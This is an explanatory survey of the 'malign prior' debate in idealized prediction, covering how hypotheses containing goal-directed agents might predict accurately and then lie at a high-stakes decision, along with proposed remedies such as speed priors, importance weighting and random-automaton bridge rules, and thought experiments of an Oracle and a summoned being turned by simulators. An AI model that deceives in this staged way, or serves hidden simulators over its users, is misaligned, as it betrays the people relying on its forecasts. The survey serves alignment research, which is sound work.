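# Proposed remedies for malign hypotheses in idealized predictors and imitators

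## What is a malign hypothesis, and why might more data not remove it?

A malign hypothesis is an explanation of data that contains agents with their own goals, who predict the data accurately until a false prediction would serve those goals. The idea comes from the theory of ideal prediction, which studies a learner with unlimited computing power that considers every explanation a computer could run and trusts simpler ones more. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this learner would put much of its trust in explanations containing such agents, at least when people used its predictions to make important decisions.

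Nobody can build the ideal learner, because no algorithm computes its predictions exactly. Researchers study it because it is the cleanest model of learning from data with a preference for simplicity. They disagree about whether the problem of malign hypotheses carries over to predictors that could exist.

### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff published the scheme in 1964. It uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and gives it a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. The Solomonoff prior of a data string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A given 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^−20, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output starts with x. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add useless bits to the end of a shorter one.) Each extra bit halves a program's weight.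 Running time does not affect the weight, so a program that needs a trillion years to print its first symbol counts as much as a fast one of equal length.

To predict, the learner compares continuations. The probability of a 1 after the data x is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the same predictor in Bayesian terms. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to data strings and has a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. The predictor's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The two descriptions agree up to a constant factor.

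Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine. Any two differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be very large, and Christiano's argument uses it.

The Bayesian version assumes realizability, which means that the true hypothesis, the one that generates the data, has a prior weight above zero. Suppose this weight is w and the true hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty. It then contributes at least w to the learner's average, so the learner assigns the whole observed sequence a probability of at least w. That probability is the product of the probabilities p that the learner assigns to the actual next symbol at each step, so the sum of −ln p over all steps is at most ln(1/w). Because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, the probability that the learner puts on wrong symbols, summed over all steps,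 is also at most ln(1/w).

With w = 2^−K this comes to about 0.69 K. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a matching bound on outright mistakes of about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence. So the learner makes finitely many mistakes on an infinite sequence, and fewer if the truth is simple. For a random source, a similar bound holds for the expected squared gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. These guarantees are unusually strong for learning theory.

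### A small update

A learner might have only three hypotheses about a source of ones and zeros. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip. The true hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and with certainty. The malign hypothesis does the same for 1,000 steps, but the agents inside it lie at step 1,001. The malign hypothesis starts out four times as probable as the true one, the advantage a program two bits shorter would have.

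| Steps observed | Coin | Malign | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | about 0 | 0 | about 1 |

The coin hypothesis quickly loses its influence, since each observed bit halves its weight relative to the other two. The malign and true hypotheses both gave probability 1 to everything observed, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number, and the ratio stays at four to one in favour of the malign hypothesis. It would still be four to one after a million steps if the agents waited that long. At step 1,001 the learner puts 80 per cent on the wrong bit. Observing the correct bit then eliminates the malign hypothesis, and the learner makes no further errors.

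The error bound held throughout. It allows a total error of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. The coin hypothesis caused about 1.9 of error in the early steps, and the lie caused another 0.8.

The 0.08 in this example is suspicious because it assumes that a malign hypothesis can be simpler than the true one. If somebody wrote the lie into a program by hand, the program would contain everything in the true program, plus the switching time and the instruction to switch. This extra information lowers the program's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n ones in a row, the Solomonoff predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n. Hand-written malign programs are therefore in the mixture but have little weight, and Christiano's argument is about malign programs that nobody wrote.

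### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument with rough numbers. Xu first observes that very short programs can contain whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, can hold a working computer, and programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life would fit in 8 more bytes, and a rule for reading output from the grid in another 2. The total is around 16 bytes, and Xu's cautious range is 10 to 1,000.

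If such a universe runs for long enough, life may evolve in it, and some of that life will have preferences and spread. The program does not have to describe these agents, just as the laws of physics do not have to describe elephants. The prior ignores running time, so the agents can think for as long as they like.

Suppose these agents work out that their own physics is simple. They can then infer that their universe has significant weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that what they do in the place where a program would naturally read its output will affect the forecasts of anyone who uses that prior. Influence over those forecasts could be very valuable to them. Xu gives a deliberately contrived example, in which a civilization asks its predictor which program to write and run next. Agents who control the answer could have their own program started in another universe.

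So the agents simulate other universes and look for places where somebody is about to base an important decision on this prior. They compute the data that the predictor there will see and write it at the chosen spot, for instance in one particular cell at regular intervals. Because they are simulating the world that produces the data, their forecasts are as good as those of the true hypothesis until the important decision arrives, when they write something else.

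A malign hypothesis need not be more complex than an honest predictor. Its program consists of simple physics and a simple readout. Agents that arise within that physics devise the plan to be accurate first and lie later, so the plan adds no length to the program.

### Two claimed advantages

None of this would matter if the true hypothesis were far shorter. Christiano argues that it isn't, because it has to include more than the laws of our universe, which may be short. It also needs a bridge rule, which gives the location of the learner's observations in the modelled universe. If the data come from a camera, the bridge rule has to specify one planet among a great many, one device on it, and how that device turns light into bits. This rule probably makes up most of the true hypothesis's length. The malign hypothesis needs a bridge rule too, but the agents can find the spot that is easiest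 to specify and put the data there.

Malign hypotheses do lose some weight because the agents in them could transmit many different data streams and will transmit this one only some of the time. If the agents choose this stream with probability 1/1,000, their hypothesis loses about 10 bits, just as it would if its program were 10 bits longer. If they picked a camera at random from everywhere in our universe, their hypothesis would lose about as many bits as the true bridge rule contains, and they would gain no advantage.

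The agents have no reason to pick their targets at random. They care only about cases where somebody feeds the data to a predictor that uses this particular prior, so they choose among those. Conditioning on this fact is called the anthropic update. In one of Christiano's illustrations, only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, so the restriction saves the agents about 50 bits. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses come to between 30 and 40 bits, a factor of a billion to a trillion in relative weight.

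If the laws of the two universes are about equally long, the malign hypothesis outweighs the benign one when those savings in description length exceed the bits needed to specify where the agents' output is read, plus a penalty for the chance that they never take up the project. Christiano concedes that the outcome depends on these constants. Nobody has measured them, and it is hard to see how anyone would.

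One reply is that the honest side could make the same update with a short program that, in effect, finds a data stream someone is predicting with this prior for an important purpose. Christiano answers that such a program must describe the prior, which takes more bits than describing a simple universe. Skeptics doubt that agents can get around the same overhead with fewer bits.

A deeper doubt is whether the agents could act at all. They live in the machine's working memory, and the output goes to a tape that they cannot see and that has no effect on them. They therefore cannot observe which part of their universe, if any, is read out, and they have no particular reason to think it is a spot that looks special from inside. Christiano replies that a camera on Earth is also a very odd place for a program to read from. Among readout rules that produce anything coherent, he expects far more to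 read from something a determined civilization can control, such as the most energetic events in its universe, than from one camera built by people who knew nothing about the readout. The agents can write to many such places at once, and they lose little when an attempt fails.

Xu also considers the objection that simulating other universes takes computing power the agents could use for things they value, and answers that the amount needed is roughly fixed while the universes to influence are many. Another objection is that groups of agents with opposed goals might cancel one another out. But weight falls off exponentially with length, so one simple universe may dominate any given decision. The debate has gone on for years. As of February 2026, abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten essays, including one that accepts that the prior is malign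 but has "It's not a big deal" in its title.

### Why the error bound does not settle it

The guarantee limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter write that bounds on the total "say nothing about the nth prediction itself", and their sharper result for single predictions gives only a weak guarantee when the sequence is complex, as a camera feed surely is. If the true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, Leike's count allows nearly 1,400 mistakes. These would be harmless in weather forecasts. But if one answer in the sequence decides what program a civilization runs next, a mistake there may be enough to do serious harm, and agents who can choose when to cause an error will cause it there.

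The mathematics also assumes that losses are bounded, with the worst possible outcome scaled to 1. This convention is legitimate, but it means that a catastrophe and an ordinary worst-case error count equally toward the total loss allowed.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives two bounds on the errors a learner can still make after seeing some data. The first is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the truth given those data, plus the number needed to specify how many observations there have been. For a source that repeats one random full-colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the old bound allows over six million errors, while this one allows a small constant number from the second image on. But the term for the number of observations grows slowly without limit, and the bound also includes an unspecified additive constant.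 The second bound removes the growing term for typical data but keeps the constant. Neither bound excludes a single well-timed lie, because neither falls below one error at a time we could specify.

### The large-data argument and its gap

There is a good case that enough data solves the problem anyway. If the total error is finite, the error still to come must shrink towards zero. For a deterministic source, a stronger result holds, which is that the probability the learner gives to the entire true future tends to one. The combined weight of all hypotheses that will ever go wrong on that sequence therefore tends to zero, including those whose agents are still predicting correctly while waiting to deviate. Weights sum to at most one, so hypotheses that go wrong later and later can't keep causing significant errors forever.

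John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used this point to challenge the malign-prior argument. In the long run, the ideal predictor does as well as the best program in every world that a computer could generate, so agents who sacrifice any accuracy to gain influence lose all their influence. If the predictor receives enough data before anyone asks it anything, the malign hypotheses must be gone. Wentworth adds that nobody can compute how much data is enough. In the small example above, a learner who stopped training at step 999 would have had no warning.

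Wentworth also found a gap in the guarantee. The guarantee covers worlds that a computer could generate, and the Solomonoff predictor is not computable. If a world's course depends on the predictor's own output, no hypothesis in the learner's set describes that world, so realizability fails and the guarantee does not apply. For example, someone could use a copy of the predictor to find out what it will say and then make the opposite happen every time. Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a milder form of the same problem. People consult predictors to act on the answers, so the exception includes most of the uses anyone would care about.

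Wentworth concluded that malignness is a property of the predictor in certain environments, not of the prior alone, and that a better theory of learners who are part of the world they predict would probably make the problem disappear. Christiano disagreed. He argued that the agents need only some important decisions on which the learner never gets feedback, and the ability to recognize those decisions. If nobody ever finds out the right answer, no amount of data counts against the hypothesis that gave the wrong one. He agreed, however, that the exact universal prior is unlikely to matter much in practice.

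Christiano's reply seems harder to answer than Wentworth's. Better mathematics might close Wentworth's gap, but the lack of feedback on the decisions that matter most comes from how people would use such a system.

### Predictors, imitators and reward-seeking agents

The damage a malign hypothesis can do depends on how the learner uses the hypothesis's forecasts. A pure predictor only reports probabilities, so any harm comes through the people who act on them.

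An imitator predicts what a demonstrator, the person or process it copies, would do, and then takes that action itself. If the prediction is wrong, nobody checks it before the imitator acts on it. The imitator also bases its next prediction on a history that includes its own actions, so one bad action may put it in a situation the demonstrator has never been in.

A reward-seeking agent has hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and it picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. A malign hypothesis can mislead the agent by predicting a large reward for one disastrous act, or by predicting that some action would go badly, so that the agent never tries it and never tests the false belief. Learning can also be much slower. Chernov and colleagues note that when a learner is told only whether it was right, and not the correct answer, the bound on errors can grow from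 K to 2^K.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, compare an imitator with a reward-seeking agent that can ask a mentor for help. They expect the imitator to act mostly as the mentor would, because that is its aim. The reward-seeker is attractive because it might do considerably better than its mentor. They support this with a proof for one toy example and otherwise with informal arguments, and they note that the one stronger performance guarantee known for agents in general environments rules out safe behaviour.

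The proposed remedies fall into six families: better priors, agents that refuse to be influenced, learners that defer to a human when their hypotheses disagree, pessimistic imitation, boxed agents with short horizons, and infra-Bayesian methods.

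## Can a better prior keep malign hypotheses from winning?

In Christiano's argument, malign hypotheses save description length through the anthropic update and an easier bridge rule. An obvious repair is to change the prior so that benign hypotheses get the same savings, or so that no hypothesis does. Several researchers have tried this, but so far they have produced only sketches, each with a known difficulty.

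### Taylor's chain of fixes

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, alignment researcher Jessica Taylor works through one kind of fix in several steps. In Taylor's example, people give a predictor a string of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which will come from a human who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. If the prediction is good, the users get the result of a year's thought immediately, but they also act on it a year before anyone can check it.

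The first repair is to build the anthropic update into the predictor. The result, a "naturalized" inductor, would model itself as a physical object in a universe and predict what comes next for predictors like itself that have received the same data. Taylor suggests only that somebody might invent one. If they did, the agents in a malign hypothesis would no longer know anything useful that the predictor had not taken into account.

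But if a predictor bases its predictions on what happens to its copies, anyone who can make copies could manipulate it. Aliens could use part of their resources to guess what data predictors on other planets might receive. They could then build a great many naturalized inductors and feed each one the guessed data, followed by a message of their choosing, such as a manipulative text that would let them take over the users' system. If they guess well, most of the inductors in the universe that have seen these data belong to them. With one sealed room on Earth and 999 forgeries, a predictor that counts all of them equally gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9 per cent.

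This is worse than the original problem in one respect. In Christiano's argument the agents live inside a false hypothesis, so giving the true hypothesis more weight would help. Here the agents live in the true universe, so even a predictor with correct physics would still expect their message.

Taylor argues that teaching the predictor to ignore simulations would not help, because the aliens could influence real observers instead. They could use some of the many galaxies to keep "zoos", real planets that resemble the ones on which life evolves naturally. Tiny machines hidden in each zoo would influence what the human in the sealed room says. Most physical Earths would then be zoo Earths, and on most of them the important message would be the aliens'.

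A natural Earth may shape a large part of the universe, while the inhabitants of a zoo control very little because the aliens own everything around them. The next repair, importance weighting, uses this difference by counting each copy of the predictor in proportion to how much of the universe its users' decisions will affect. In the example with 999 forgeries, the natural Earth would need 999 times the weight of a typical zoo just to equal the zoos' combined weight.

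But this requires a definition of "how much of the universe", and volume is not an adequate measure. If humans can live in some regions and not in others, a predictor near the habitable ones should count for more. The aliens can exploit any error in the measure by giving their zoos control of a worthless region that it rates highly, which restores the zoos' weight. The measure therefore has to be right before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. Taylor was pessimistic about this, and reports that Christiano was too.

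### Kosoy's two tiers

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied in the comments that nobody needs to write an importance measure by hand. If aliens really have made copies of an agent that are about to see something strange, the agent is right to take that possibility seriously. But if the copy on the natural Earth has far more influence than the others, an agent that cares about consequences will act as though it were that copy, because its choice matters most there. The agent only needs the correct utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how good they are.

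Kosoy conceded that this moves the problem to how the agent obtains its utility function. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches a human teacher and infers what the teacher is trying to achieve. If the aliens can corrupt the agent's predictions about the teacher, they can also corrupt the utility function.

Kosoy therefore proposed splitting the task in two. The first part is to get the probability of the correct hypothesis into the same range as those of the malicious ones. The second is to behave well while both kinds still have non-negligible probability.

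For the first part, the designers would let hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. A hypothesis like "find the place in spacetime where this code is running" would then be short. Honest hypotheses would no longer have to include a description of the prior, whose length Christiano had counted against them. The designers might also let hypotheses refer to models of physics, or even bridge rules, in the same way. A search for the code would also find the aliens' forged copies, since they run it too, but at this stage Kosoy was asking only that honest and malign hypotheses have comparable weights.

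In the second part, malicious hypotheses can't always disagree with the correct one, because they lose weight whenever they do and the agent sees what the teacher actually does. Attackers would therefore postpone the disagreement. The agent would respond by heavily discounting times when its hypotheses conflict, and learn what the teacher is working towards over the period when the hypotheses agree. These would be instrumental goals, such as keeping resources and options, rather than the teacher's ultimate values. A reply in the same thread called this a decent approach for anyone content with instrumental goals and gradual bootstrapping, and compared it to KWIK learning, in which a learner may decline to answer when it is unsure.

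Kosoy's version needs a weaker prior than Taylor's chain, because the prior does not have to make malign hypotheses improbable. Something outside the prior then has to deal with the disagreement.

### Charging for computing time

Another proposed remedy starts from the intuition that aliens should be irrelevant to the prediction. Predicting what a person in a room will say should require only a good model of the person and the room. A zoo hypothesis also includes an alien civilization and the universe around it, which take extra computation. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so it does not penalize the hypothesis for that computation.

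A speed prior penalizes programs for running time as well as length. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Schmidhuber was asking which prior our own universe might have been drawn from, not working on safety, and he argued that a prior limited by computing resources was perhaps the most plausible candidate. In a simple version, a program's weight is 2^−length divided by the number of steps it runs, so doubling the running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

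Under a speed prior, a program that runs for 10^120 steps loses about 400 bits, while Xu's guesses for the anthropic update gave the malign side a gain of only 30 to 40 bits. But the full true hypothesis also has to run a universe, so it would lose about as much. The penalty would decisively favor honest hypotheses only if malign ones had to simulate a whole universe and honest ones did not. The hypotheses that do well under a speed prior are fast approximations of whatever the predictor is observing.

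Taylor still expected the speed prior to fail, because a hypothesis can reason about aliens without simulating them, just as people can. It might combine a description of physics with an efficient reasoner, something like a logical inductor. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reasoner could estimate the probability that Earth is in a zoo and predict accordingly. Such a hypothesis is short and quick to run. Taylor was unsure how these hypotheses would fit into a naturalized inductor, but thought it would be odd if that combination solved the problem.

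One commenter disagreed, asking whether the reasoner would have to simulate the aliens after all to predict the bits they will send. The commenter also asked why a zoo Earth with one particular controlled message would ever get more weight than an Earth that nobody controls. The commenter saw one possible answer, that there are very many zoos, each with about the same weight as the real Earth.

Neither side gave numbers, but the objection seems right for messages that are hard to guess. A reasoner that knows only that some alien wants something has to spread its probability over a huge number of texts, so each gets very little. The objection is weaker when the attackers' aims are easy to work out, since a clever reasoner might then predict the message from those aims.

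Christiano gave another reason for doubt in an exchange with Michael Cohen, whose boxed agent, BoMAI, limits memory instead of time. Our physics might take only 1,000 bits to specify. A fast approximation good enough for prediction is likely to be longer, perhaps a million bits, because it consists of shortcuts and special cases. The hypothesis that a speed prior is meant to favor has to specify all million bits. A hypothesis containing a scientist needs only the 1,000 bits of physics, plus a few more to specify the scientist, who then derives the shortcuts by thinking. On those figures, the hypothesis with the scientist wins easily, even though the speed prior was supposed to exclude scientists with goals of their own.

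Cohen thought it unfair to compare the scientist with the prior, because the scientist has seen data and the prior has not. Cohen argued that the prior, once updated on the same data, would also favour good approximations. Christiano replied that the scientist's advantage comes from reasoning about which approximations suit a given physics, not from the data. Cohen also argued that a program that does science honestly must be shorter than one that does science and then betrays its user. This second argument is a serious one, and they did not resolve it.

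Christiano did think a steep enough penalty on running time might work. He could see good arguments for it only in the limit where the prior depends almost entirely on running time and hardly at all on simplicity, and he expected the necessary penalty to grow with the amount of computation the underlying physics requires. One way to make the penalty steep is to measure hypotheses as circuits, in which every operation is a separate component that has to be specified. A short program can run a loop a billion times, but the equivalent circuit needs a billion components. Taylor mentions a related suggestion of Christiano's, that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own correctly set parameters, so extended reasoning about aliens would require a great many of them.

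Kosoy has argued that even steep penalties may fail when the predictor is imitating a human. Emulating a brain already takes so much computation that adding a malign agent on top would increase the total only slightly, so only an extreme penalty could make the malign hypothesis much less likely than the benign one. Designers can change a prior only so far before the learner needs an impractical amount of data, and an extreme penalty might also make the learner generalize badly. Kosoy found Christiano's circuit version the most appealing, but pointed out that it applies only to inputs of a fixed size.

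Interest in the idea revived around 2022, by then mostly for trained networks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned mixture of speed and simplicity penalties can largely prevent deception that arises because the prior favours it, but does not address deception that arises from the order in which a network learns things. A survey, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), describes the technique as resting on a conjecture. Evan Hubinger once hoped that a circuit prior would rule out deceptive models but later concluded that it does not.

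All these proposals assume that deceiving takes noticeably more computation than predicting honestly. This is plainly true if a hypothesis has to simulate a galaxy, but nobody has shown that it is true if the hypothesis only involves reasoning about one.

### A random automaton as the bridge rule

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a prior aimed at the bridge rule, in the discussion under Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post describes an imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. How often it may have to ask depends on two numbers. The malign mass ε is an assumed upper limit on the total prior probability of malign hypotheses, and the prior floor δ is an assumed lower limit on the prior probability of the true one. If ε is vastly larger than δ, the imitator may have to ask for help an impossible number of times. Christiano gave significant probability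 to ε/δ being 2^100 or more.

Kosoy agreed that the bridge rule was a likely cause. A malign hypothesis explains the learner's location by the fact that it is worth attacking, which makes the bridge rule much shorter. Kosoy's remedy is to draw the physics and the bridge rule from two different priors.

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number of states n from a simple distribution with a very high average, such as one in which the probability of n is proportional to n^−(1+α) for a small positive α.
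3. Build a finite automaton with n states and fill in its table of transitions at random.
4. Run the output of h through the automaton, and treat the result as the data.

A finite automaton is about the simplest kind of computer. It has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time, and a table gives its next state based on its current state and the symbol it reads. An automaton with two states can track whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a roughly similar readout as an example, the parity of the number of cells in a Game of Life universe.

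Small values of α make the automata enormous. With α = 0.01, about 87 per cent of them have more than a million states.

Step 1 supplies the physics, which should have a short description but may take a great deal of compute to run. Steps 2 and 3 supply the bridge rule, which should take little compute but may have a very long description. In a simplicity prior, a location with a simple description gets extra weight, and the agents in a malign hypothesis take advantage of this by writing their output in such a place. The random table removes this advantage because a neat table is no more likely to come up than any other particular table of the same size. Every hypothesis also receives the same large allowance for its bridge rule, whether or not the rule requires it. Kosoy concluded that a malign hypothesis would no longer gain anything from having a shorter bridge rule.

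The new prior is a kind of simplicity prior, so it differs from the old one only by a constant factor, as any two universal priors do. Kosoy acknowledged this, and added that the source of the trouble is also "merely" a constant factor. Kosoy only sketched the proposal, but thought it should be possible to prove roughly that two agents in the same universe, with this prior and about the same information, end up with similar beliefs as α shrinks towards zero. If so, an agent's beliefs would hardly depend on where in the universe its sensors were.

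### Giant universes and the counting reply

Christiano had tried something similar and had run into a problem with giant universes. A very short program can run every possible program by giving each a few steps in turn and adding new ones as it goes. A hypothesis could take this program as its "physics" and use the bridge rule to select one program's output. If complexity in the bridge rule carries no penalty, every program counts as equally simple, so the prior no longer favors simple physics and the bridge rule can supply any explanation at all. Christiano wasn't sure whether the automaton version avoided this problem.

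Kosoy replied that the bridge rule adds complexity, and supported this by counting states. Picking out a program of length n requires a particular automaton with at least about n states. The question is how likely a random automaton with m states, where m is much larger than n, is to contain that particular automaton.

There are m!/(m−n)! ways to assign the n required roles to the m states, which is about m^n when m is large. With binary input, each of the n states has two outgoing transitions, so 2n table entries must be right. Each is right with probability 1/m, so all of them are right with probability m^(−2n). Multiplying this by the number of assignments gives about m^(−n). A simplicity prior penalizes a program of length n by a factor of only 2^(−n).

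Specifying a 100-bit program the ordinary way takes 100 bits, while specifying it through an automaton with a million states takes nearly 2,000. A hypothesis with its physics encoded in the bridge rule is therefore far less probable than one with its physics specified directly.

The count looks like a sound answer to the giant universes, but it also casts some doubt on the original claim. If a rule that needs n states has probability m^−n, then with a million states, each state the rule needs adds a penalty of about 20 bits. Two bridge rules get similar penalties only if they need about the same number of states. A parity readout needs two. If reading a camera on Earth needs 50, its penalty is more than 900 bits larger. The old malign programs are also still in the mixture, each paired with a trivial automaton that passes its output through unchanged. So the proposal removes the advantage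 of a place that is easy to describe, but it also requires that attackers have no place that a small machine can easily read.

Kosoy has since worked on both parts of the problem, with a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism that does away with bridge rules, and with better ways to measure an automaton's complexity. Counting states is crude because an automaton with a short description can need exponentially many. Cataltepe and Kosoy define a language for building automata from smaller parts, so that the measured complexity is closer to the length of the description. *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta*, a project proposal that builds on this work, seeks a measure of simplicity more informative than program length. Neither presents a result about malign hypotheses.

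### Fix the prior, or keep up with the attacker?

Christiano's larger worry was about the whole approach of trying to write down the right prior. He listed several things that can make a prior predictably bad, including the bridge rule, the missing anthropic update, the choice of programming language, logical facts that the attackers learn during their own evolution, and the designers' philosophical naivety. He feared that unless the designers get every one of these nearly right, an attacker will find the remaining flaw.

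Christiano gives an example of how a learner can end up replacing a bad prior. Suppose the prior favors short programs, but its programming language requires every character to be written ten times in a row. A true hypothesis of 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. But a program could begin with an interpreter for a better language, which takes 1,000 characters instead of 100, and then state the true hypothesis in that language in another 1,000. This program is only 2,000 characters long, so it gets more weight than the direct version. In effect, the learner has found a better prior inside its own and uses that one to make its predictions.

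An interpreter that implements a better prior is harmless. But Christiano worries that agents who have long enough to think will also arrive at better priors than "draw a random program", and that the simplest indirect route to a better prior will often run through such an agent. The agent predicts well because it has some reason to, and it may stop if that reason no longer holds.

Christiano therefore preferred a standard he called epistemic competitiveness. Designers would try to build a predictor that reasons at least as well as any attacker inside one of its hypotheses, rather than list every consideration in advance. The predictor would then notice whatever the attacker notices. If the attacker realizes that certain decisions matter more and simulates only those, the predictor should realize the same thing and give more weight to being in one of those situations, which removes the attacker's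 advantage. He added that a predictor that falls short of this standard will be in trouble for other reasons anyway.

In the same discussion, Cohen raised a puzzle that bears on whether a better prior could work. If a malign model beats the true one, then on data generated by that malign model, a second malign model should beat the first, a third should beat the second, and so on without end. Christiano saw no reason to expect this regress. The first malign model wins because it replaces a bad prior with a better one, and after that there may be nothing left to improve. He allowed that a different malign model might still win at each greater length of data. But if he is right about the first step, the attackers' advantage is finite, and a good enough prior could eliminate it.

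Cohen suggested that a malign model must contain an honest one, because it has to compute the true answer before it can decide whether to lie, and that the honest part alone should be simpler. Christiano replied that a part is not always simpler than the whole. A short program may generate and run a long one, which is then part of the short program's computation. One would have to build into the predictor the reasoning the attacker uses to compress the data. Christiano called this the real difficulty and said he spends most of his time on it. He thought that if it could be done, the simplest model would be safe to use and no further remedy would be needed.

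Kosoy did not understand the competitiveness proposal and asked for a link to it, but also disputed the premise that every gap is dangerous. Suppose the prior is biased towards universes built on a discrete grid, and ours is not one. This lowers δ, the weight of the truth. But the alien civilizations with the most weight under this prior will also live in grid universes. They will tend to share the bias, so they will consider grid universes the most likely and target predictors there. Fewer of them will target us, so ε also falls, and the ratio between the two stays about the same.

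This is a good argument about biases that the attackers share, but most of Christiano's examples involve attackers who recognize the designers' mistake and deliberately target its victims. Agents who have studied how young civilizations choose their priors would know about the grid bias and could correct for it. Kosoy still expected a "good enough" match to be possible, much as any two reasonable programming languages give similar priors, but did not claim to have one. Kosoy wrote that specifying the correct prior in full would be most of the way to building a general AI.

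## Is it an error to believe such hypotheses, and could an agent refuse to be moved by them?

People who try to repair the prior assume that the predictor gives malign hypotheses too much weight. Some authors doubt this. They think a good reasoner in the predictor's position might well reach similar beliefs, so the remedy has to be to change what people ask the predictor or how an agent acts on its beliefs.

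### A story without Turing machines

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu calls the prior's notion of simplicity unintuitive because it ignores running time, which suggests that a predictor with a more ordinary notion would be safe. In a review, Kosoy used a fantasy story to argue that Xu had misidentified what makes the prior malign.

A being wakes without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards who say they have summoned it to save their world. It wants to help, and it is clever enough to work out the physics of that world quickly. But the physics does not explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a patch of sea. So it studies which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want. It finds that many of them would simulate exactly its point of view to make it believe it is in such a simulation. This explains why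 it is the summoned being, and it begins serving the simulators.

Kosoy draws three conditions from the story. The agent prefers simple explanations, it can reason well enough to think about other universes, and its hypotheses directly describe its own observations. Kosoy calls an agent that meets the third condition "cartesian", and this condition is why hypotheses need a bridge rule. Every powerful agent needs a preference for simplicity, and a defense that relies on the agent being too weak to think about simulators will fail once the agent improves. Kosoy therefore expects a robust defense to require agents that are not cartesian. The review is informal, but if it is right, a speed prior does not remove the danger.

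### The Oracle and the President

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without the simplicity prior. In Matolcsi's story, humanity has an honest, superintelligent Oracle and a border dispute with an alien civilization. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

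On ordinary grounds, war looks better. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a moment like this would take little compute, because the simulation needs to contain only the Oracle and its observations. There could be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one, so it is probably simulated, and a likely purpose is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. It also concludes that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show it an approving President only if it recommends giving in. The Oracle reports that giving in is more likely to win approval, and the humans hand over the territory.

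Matolcsi does not think the Oracle is mistaken about where it is, because most beings with its observations really are in simulations. One difficulty is that the humans have different evidence. A farmer on the border can object that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle, and the Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed.

Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for a probability at all. The humans needed an answer weighted by importance, since the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects almost nothing. Matolcsi reasons this way about his own life, so his decisions stay nearly normal despite his strange beliefs. He gives a decent chance to being in a short simulation that ends with a thank-you message in the sky, but he would turn down a $100 bet on it, because the money would be worthless to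 him if he were about to be switched off.

An infinite universe contains infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, so simple counting doesn't work. One way to get finite numbers is to use the Solomonoff prior, which weights each situation by the length of its description. The simulators then need only one copy instead of millions, provided it is somewhere easy to describe in a simple universe.

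If Matolcsi is right, the humans needed to ask a different question, and a more accurate prior would not have helped them. The answer to that question would depend on a measure of importance, which Taylor found hard to write down.

Several commenters returned to the objection that groups with opposed goals should cancel one another out. Matolcsi replied that nearly all possible simulators share an interest in our handing power to an AI whose job is to find out what simulators want and provide it. This seems a good answer to the claim that the groups cancel perfectly, but it still requires the Oracle to learn something about the simulators' values, and one commenter thought that no amount of computing power would make that possible in general. Another said that the Oracle was defective, since its makers wanted accuracy in the real world. That is true, but nobody in the discussion explained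 how to build an Oracle that is indifferent to its accuracy in simulations. Matolcsi accepts that the argument probably has little practical importance for now.

### What the ideal predictor gets wrong

Cole Wyeth, who studies idealized agents, used to argue from a similar premise that if sound reasoning leads the ideal predictor to believe it may be in a simulation, then people should believe it too, and the predictor's belief is not the result of an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he partly gave up this view.

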